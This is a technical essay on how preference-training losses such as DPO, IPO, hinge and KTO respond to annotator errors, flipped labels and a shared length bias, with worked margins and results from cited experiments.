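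Developers who collect several judgements per pair can choose between the two rules without changing the loss. If they record every judgement, DPO and IPO follow average win rates. If they record only the majority's choice for each pair, a majority winner beats every other response in the data, so it has the highest average win rate for every μ. In the 60/40 example, IPO would then put a above b by 1/(3τ), with equal numbers of comparisons, and DPO would also rank a first. However, the data would no longer show the size of each majority.

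## Annotators who make mistakes

Two annotators with different tastes can disagree without either being wrong. An error is a recorded preference for the response that is worse by the annotator's own standards, or by the standard the developer asked the annotator to apply. Preference data rarely show which judgements are errors. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that over 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless dialogues is inconsistent, but annotators who honestly disagree would also produce inconsistent feedback.

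The effect of annotator errors depends on their pattern. Some errors occur at the same rate on every pair, as when annotators occasionally click the wrong button. Others depend on the pair or the annotator. For example, people make more mistakes on long technical answers than on short simple ones. Annotators can also share a bias, such as preferring longer answers regardless of content.

### Flips at a constant rate

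Suppose every judgement has the same chance ε of landing on the wrong response. If a share η of error-free judgements would favour y, the recorded share is (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η), so

2 × (recorded share) − 1 = (1 − 2ε)(2η − 1).

At ε = 0.2, every majority moves 40% of the way towards an even split, as it would if annotators guessed at random 40% of the time. The table gives the best margin for a single pair before and after these flips.

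| True share | Recorded share | DPO, β × margin | IPO, τ × margin | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 → 0.24 | 0.10 → 0.06 | δ → δ |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 → 1.05 | 0.40 → 0.24 | δ → δ |
| 100% | 80% | infinite → 1.39 | 0.50 → 0.30 | δ or more → δ |

All of IPO's margins shrink to 60% of their former size. This also holds when margins have to add up, because the least-squares scores are proportional to the targets. Flips at a constant rate therefore have the same effect on IPO as a larger τ, and a developer who knows the rate can undo that effect by multiplying τ by 0.6.

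DPO's margins shrink unevenly. The margin for a 60% majority falls to 59% of its original size and the margin for a 90% majority falls to 48%, so no single change to β restores both. The flips also make Bradley–Terry misspecified for data it would otherwise fit. If annotators follow Bradley–Terry and prefer a to b and b to c 90% of the time, they prefer a to c 98.8% of the time. After the flips, the recorded shares are 74%, 74% and 79%, but under Bradley–Terry two steps of 74% should give 89%. The linear choice model still fits after the flips, because a straight line that shrinks towards one half stays straight. DPO's ranking is also unchanged when both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, because it then follows average win rates, which all move towards one half by the same factor.

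The score gap that minimises the hinge loss on a single pair is the same at any flip rate below one half, but the scores that minimise the loss over several pairs can still change. If annotators all rank a above b and b above c, scores of 2δ, δ and 0 bring the hinge loss to zero when no labels are flipped. These scores still minimise the loss when 20% of labels are flipped. At 40%, the loss is lowest when a is only δ above c, and b can lie anywhere from c's score to a's without changing the loss. IPO would still put b midway between a and c.

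In KTO, flips change the labels of single responses. Flips at ε = 0.2 lower a response's approval from 70% to 62%. With equal weights, the approval threshold is 50% and training still promotes the response. If λ_U is twice λ_D, the threshold is 66.7%, so training suppresses a response it would have promoted without the flips. Developers avoid this by setting the weights so that the threshold equals the share of "desirable" labels in the noisy data, because flips change that share by the same rule as each response's approval.

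### Symmetric losses

The loss φ is symmetric if φ(d) + φ(−d) equals the same constant K at every margin. Its average under flips is then

(1 − ε)·φ(d) + ε·φ(−d) = (1 − 2ε)·φ(d) + εK.

The flips scale the loss down and add a constant, but do not move its minimum. This also holds when margins have to add up or when a small network limits the available scores. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this result from classification to preference training in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*.

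KTO's curve is symmetric because σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1. With equal weights, the losses for a "desirable" and an "undesirable" label therefore sum to a constant at every log-ratio. Unequal weights break this symmetry, which is why the decision above could change.

The logistic loss is not symmetric, because φ(d) + φ(−d) changes with the margin. With β = 1, the sum is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 3.10 at a margin of 3. For the hinge with δ = 1, the sum is 2 for every margin between −1 and 1, but it rises to 4 at a margin of 3. Inside the target margin, the hinge therefore has the same protection as KTO's curve. Beyond it, a wider margin increases the loss on wrong judgements without reducing the loss on correct ones, which pulled a back towards c in the example with 40% flips. IPO's squared loss is not symmetric either, and wrong judgements do move its minimum, but only by shrinking the margins uniformly.

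Nishimori and colleagues note that symmetric losses preserve the ranking of responses but cannot recover the size of their rewards. For a true share η, the average of a symmetric loss is (2η − 1)·φ(d) plus a constant, so the best margin is the same for every majority for y, as under the hinge. No loss could recover both the ranking and the reward sizes unless the flip rate were known. A recorded share of 74% may come from careful annotators who are divided, or from a true share of 90% with a fifth of the judgements flipped. A loss that reproduces preference probabilities would reproduce the recorded 74% in either case.

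If the developer does know ε, a variant of DPO called rDPO uses it to correct the loss. It replaces φ(d) with

[(1 − ε)·φ(d) − ε·φ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε),

which equals the error-free loss on average. For a recorded share of 74%, it restores the margin of 2.20. But this needs several judgements of the same pair, or a network that treats similar pairs alike. On a pair with one judgement and a margin of its own, the corrected loss falls for ever as the margin grows. At ε = 0.2, the push never drops below 40% of its initial strength, even if that one judgement is wrong.

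### How hard one wrong judgement pulls

Averages don't show what happens when the model has already learned from other examples that y is much better than y', and is then trained on a judgement in favour of y'. The next table shows how strongly this judgement pulls the margin back, relative to its pull at a margin of zero. The table uses β = δ = 1 and τ = 0.5, and its last row applies KTO's curve to the pair.

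| Loss | Margin 0 | Margin 1 | Margin 3 | Margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1.46 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IPO | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| KTO's curve | 1 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

Fujisawa and colleagues study this pull using influence functions, which measure how far the trained parameters move when a small share of the data is wrong. They find that the influence of a flipped pair levels off under DPO but grows without limit under IPO. Their printed formula for IPO mistakenly includes a logistic function, but the result is right for the squared loss.

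*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the opposite claim, that a mislabelled pair has bounded influence under IPO. This is partly true. The squared loss gives a surprising judgement more weight than any other loss in the table, but IPO keeps its own margins small, which limits how surprising a judgement can be. When both responses come independently from the same distribution, no margin at IPO's minimum exceeds 1/τ, and the gradient from a wrong judgement at that margin is three times as large as at zero.

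Fujisawa and colleagues want the influence to fall to zero, which they call the redescending property, and say that no existing alignment method has it. They compare DPO, IPO and three robust variants of DPO, but not KTO, whose pull does fall to zero. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies DPO's pull by the probability that the model gives to the recorded judgement, raised to a power that the developer chooses. If the power is one, the result equals the pull of KTO's curve in the last row.

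### Does KTO ignore wrong labels?

Ethayarajh and colleagues make this fading pull one of their explanations for KTO's results. Their Proposition 4.1 says that an example's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as its log-ratio moves far from the reference point in either direction. The proof is short. With z for the distance r − z₀, the gradient on the log-ratio has size

λ · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)),

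where λ is λ_D or λ_U, and one of the last two factors vanishes at each extreme. If a "desirable" response has a very low log-ratio, they argue, the label may well be wrong, and KTO avoids fitting it.

The proposition is correct, but it concerns extreme log-ratios rather than wrong labels. When training starts, z₀ and every log-ratio are zero, so wrong and correct labels both have the largest possible weight. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 42% of its maximum when the log-ratio is 20 away from the reference point. It falls to 2.7% at a distance of 50, where training has made the response e⁵⁰ times more or less likely.

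Suppose a user accidentally marks an answer with an invented citation as "desirable". If the model has seen many similar answers correctly labeled "undesirable", training lowers their log-ratios and this answer's too. By the time its log-ratio reaches −50, the wrong label pushes it up at only 2.7% of full strength. If the answer is unlike anything else in the data, no other examples counteract the wrong label, and the log-ratio rises until the gradient fades at the high end. A correct label added at that point also has only 2.7% of its full weight, so the fading gradient that protects the model from some labeling errors makes others hard to undo.

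The fading gradient also does not settle cases where one response has several conflicting labels. The protection in these cases comes from symmetry, because all the labels are the same distance from the reference point. With equal weights, they are scaled equally and the more common label wins.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may ignore examples that are hard to learn but correct, and so underfit. For example, if most labels train a model to answer medical questions confidently, an answer that admits uncertainty might have a log-ratio of −50, and its rare but correct "desirable" label would hardly affect training. They suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. At β = 0.01, the weight at a distance of 50 is 94% of the maximum, so the hard but correct example has much more effect. A wrong label at that distance gets the same weight, because the loss does not depend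 on whether a label is correct.

The KTO paper recommends DPO when preference data has little noise and few contradictions, and KTO when it has more. This advice is based on the theory and on KTO's results with ordinary data sets. The paper includes no experiment that flips labels to see which method's performance drops more.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues first tested the effect of flipped labels on pairs of handwritten digits. A simulated annotator preferred larger digits according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the researchers flipped a share of its 10,000 training judgements. The table shows how often small networks identified the larger digit in new pairs, averaged over five runs. "Sigmoid" is KTO's curve applied to pairs.

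| Judgements flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 68.8% |

With flips, the sigmoid loss did clearly better than the logistic loss, as the theory predicts. It also did slightly better without flips, when the logistic loss matched the annotator's choice model exactly. Matching the choice model therefore gave no advantage in ranking the digits.

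The falls in accuracy are harder to explain from the arithmetic. Flipping judgements at a constant rate below 50% leaves every majority preference unchanged, and Wills and colleagues prove that the most accurate decisions depend only on whether each preference probability is above or below one half. With unlimited data, accuracy should not have fallen much under any of these losses. But the networks were trained on 10,000 single judgements, a hundred times over, which gave them plenty of chances to memorise the wrong ones. The hinge loss has no gradient once a pair reaches its target, yet it did no better than the logistic loss, because by then the network has already fitted any wrong judgement of that pair. Accuracy also fell by 22 points under the sigmoid loss, although flips do not move its minimum. Nishimori and colleagues say that their guarantee assumes unlimited data.

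An inequality from Wills and colleagues helps show how much more data is needed when annotators flip labels. The shortfall in accuracy is at most √2 times the square root of DPO's excess loss, which is the gap between the loss and its minimum. With flips at rate ε, the shortfall measured against error-free judgements is 1/(1 − 2ε) times the shortfall measured against the recorded ones. At ε = 0.4 this factor is 5, so the excess loss must be 25 times smaller to guarantee the same true accuracy.

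In a second experiment, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two data sets, Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1. They used GPT-4o-mini to measure how often the trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers.

| Data and loss | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
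| Anthropic, sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| UltraFeedback, sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss leads in every column. Between no added flips and 40%, its lead grows from 1.3 to 2.5 points on Anthropic's data and from 3.0 to 5.2 points on UltraFeedback. At 40% flips, DPO loses about five points, far less than the thirty the logistic loss lost on digits. This is probably partly because these models went through the data only once, so they had less chance to memorise individual errors. The two measures also differ, because a model can write helpful answers without ranking every pair correctly.

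These figures are the best available evidence for KTO's curve under noise, but they do not test KTO itself, because the sigmoid loss compares two responses directly, whereas KTO judges each against a moving reference point. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied the sampled answers, so they give little indication of how much a second training run would differ. Supplying the true flip rate did not help either. Nishimori and colleagues gave it to rDPO, which scored 79.7% and 55.2% at 40% flips, practically the same as DPO.

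Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, compare DPO, IPO and a hinge on log-ratios. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with each loss on statements about a single trait, willingness to make acausal trades, and measured accuracy at different rates of label flipping over ten runs. Across several such data sets, they observed that how much accuracy fell depended on how the data were distributed.

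Their theory explains why the choice among these losses may matter little in short training runs. They assume two kinds of prompt with opposite correct answers, whose internal representations in the model form two clusters. With N judgements and few enough training steps, the error rate on new prompts is, with high probability, at most

c · exp(−Dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where c is a constant, D is the number of dimensions in the representation and γ measures how tight the clusters are. The flip rate does not appear in this bound. It matters only through a condition that ε stay below one half by an amount of order ((2 + γ)/γ)·√(log N / N). Tight clusters and large data sets therefore tolerate flip rates close to 50%, and at exactly 50% the expected error rate is 50%, whatever the data.

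The result covers all three losses because they behave alike near a margin of zero, where training on log-ratios begins. Any smooth loss is close to a straight line there, so a wrong judgement shifts the margin as much as a correct one does, in the opposite direction, and the majority of judgements determines which way it moves. The losses behave differently only once margins have grown. Im and Li's setting is much simpler than free-form writing, since each prompt calls for one of two fixed answers.

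No loss can withstand flip rates above 50%. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, tested DPO and two robust variants on Phi-3-mini with flip rates of 30% and 60%. At 60%, the factor 1 − 2ε is −0.2, so most recorded preferences are reversed. According to a reward model, DPO's answers beat the data set's preferred answers 29.8% of the time without flips, 28.2% with 30% flips and 21.8% with 60% flips. The paper's own variant reached up to 24.1% with 60% flips. A method can score well at that flip rate by learning less from the data, so the result is weak evidence that the variant can handle ordinary mistakes.

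### Errors that depend on the pair

Real annotators rarely make mistakes at a uniform rate. Nishimori and colleagues point out that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses than distinct ones, and say that their theory does not cover this. Error rates also depend on how hard the answers are to check. Suppose two pairs have the same true difference in quality. One consists of short factual answers, and 90% of annotators pick the better answer. The other consists of two long proofs, one with a subtle mistake. Few annotators check every step, so only 60% pick the correct proof.

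IPO gives the two pairs margins of 0.4/τ and 0.1/τ, and DPO gives them 2.20/β and 0.41/β. Both losses treat a difference in annotators' care as a difference in the strength of their preference. With β = 1, DPO multiplies the odds of the better factual answer by nine and those of the correct proof by only 1.5. The hinge gives both pairs a margin of δ, and KTO with equal weights promotes the better response in each, so neither has this problem, but both depend on the majority being right. If only 45% of annotators picked the correct proof, the hinge would put the flawed one ahead by δ, while DPO and IPO would put it only slightly ahead.

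DPO has an advantage when errors depend on the difference in quality in a particular way. Im and Li also consider annotators who pick y with probability σ((u(y) − u(y'))/ω), where a larger ω means less certain judgement. At ω = 2, all log-odds halve, so a 90% majority becomes 75% and a 60% majority becomes 55%. DPO's margins all shrink by half, and a developer could restore them by halving β. IPO's margins shrink unevenly, to 62% and 50% of their former size. Constant flips instead shrink IPO's margins evenly and DPO's unevenly, because each loss best handles noise that preserves its own link function.

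Annotators also differ in how careful they are. If half of them err 5% of the time and the other half 35%, and the developer assigns pairs at random, the result is the same as a constant flip rate of 20%. But if the careless half judges all the coding questions, the model learns weaker preferences about code.

Some pairs carry no information because the annotators could not tell the responses apart and guessed. If each such pair were judged many times, DPO and IPO would set its margin near zero, but a single guess looks the same as a confident choice. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that most noise-robust methods treat a judgement as either correct or flipped, and neglect pairs that should have no effect on the preference.

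### A bias that every annotator shares

Collecting more judgements averages out independent mistakes, but not a bias that annotators share. Suppose annotators follow Bradley–Terry but add a bonus for length. On quality alone, 60% would prefer a short answer to a long one, which corresponds to a difference in value of 0.41. If the extra length adds 1 to the long answer's value, the difference becomes −0.59, and only 36% pick the short answer.

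Every loss now favours the worse response. DPO puts the short answer 0.59/β behind, IPO puts it 0.14/τ behind, and the hinge puts it δ behind. KTO with equal weights suppresses it. The hinge and KTO resist constant flips best because they ignore the size of a majority, but for the same reason they treat this mistaken majority as fully reliable.

Annotators who value quality but mistakenly add a length bonus make exactly the same judgements as annotators who value length by that amount. Any loss, whatever its shape, uses only the judgements, so it must return the same policy in both cases, and that policy cannot be right for both. The biased choices also fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, with the bonus included in each response's value, so triangle-curl is zero and no test of the choice model detects the mistake.

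Methods that look for mistakes can make matters worse. Hölder-DPO flags judgements to which the trained model assigns low probability. It assumes that the model has learned the true preferences and that flipped judgements are very improbable under them. If annotators share a bias toward longer answers, the model learns that bias, and Hölder-DPO flags the judgements in which someone picked a better but much shorter answer. KTO's fading gradient would also give these judgements little weight.

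Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. They present this as one-sided noise, which their theory allows as long as each kind of error is rarer than 50%. But this annotator is wrong every time GPT-3.5 gives the better answer, so the rate of that kind of error is 100%. The annotator's judgements depend only on which model wrote each response, so a symmetric loss cannot recover from them which response was better.

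A remedy needs information from outside the judgements. If a developer suspects a length bias, comparing answers of equal length cancels it, because both answers get the same bonus. A smaller set of judgements from people who checked the answers carefully could also show how much the other annotators overvalue length. With either kind of data, DPO, IPO, the hinge loss and KTO could all learn to prefer the better answer.
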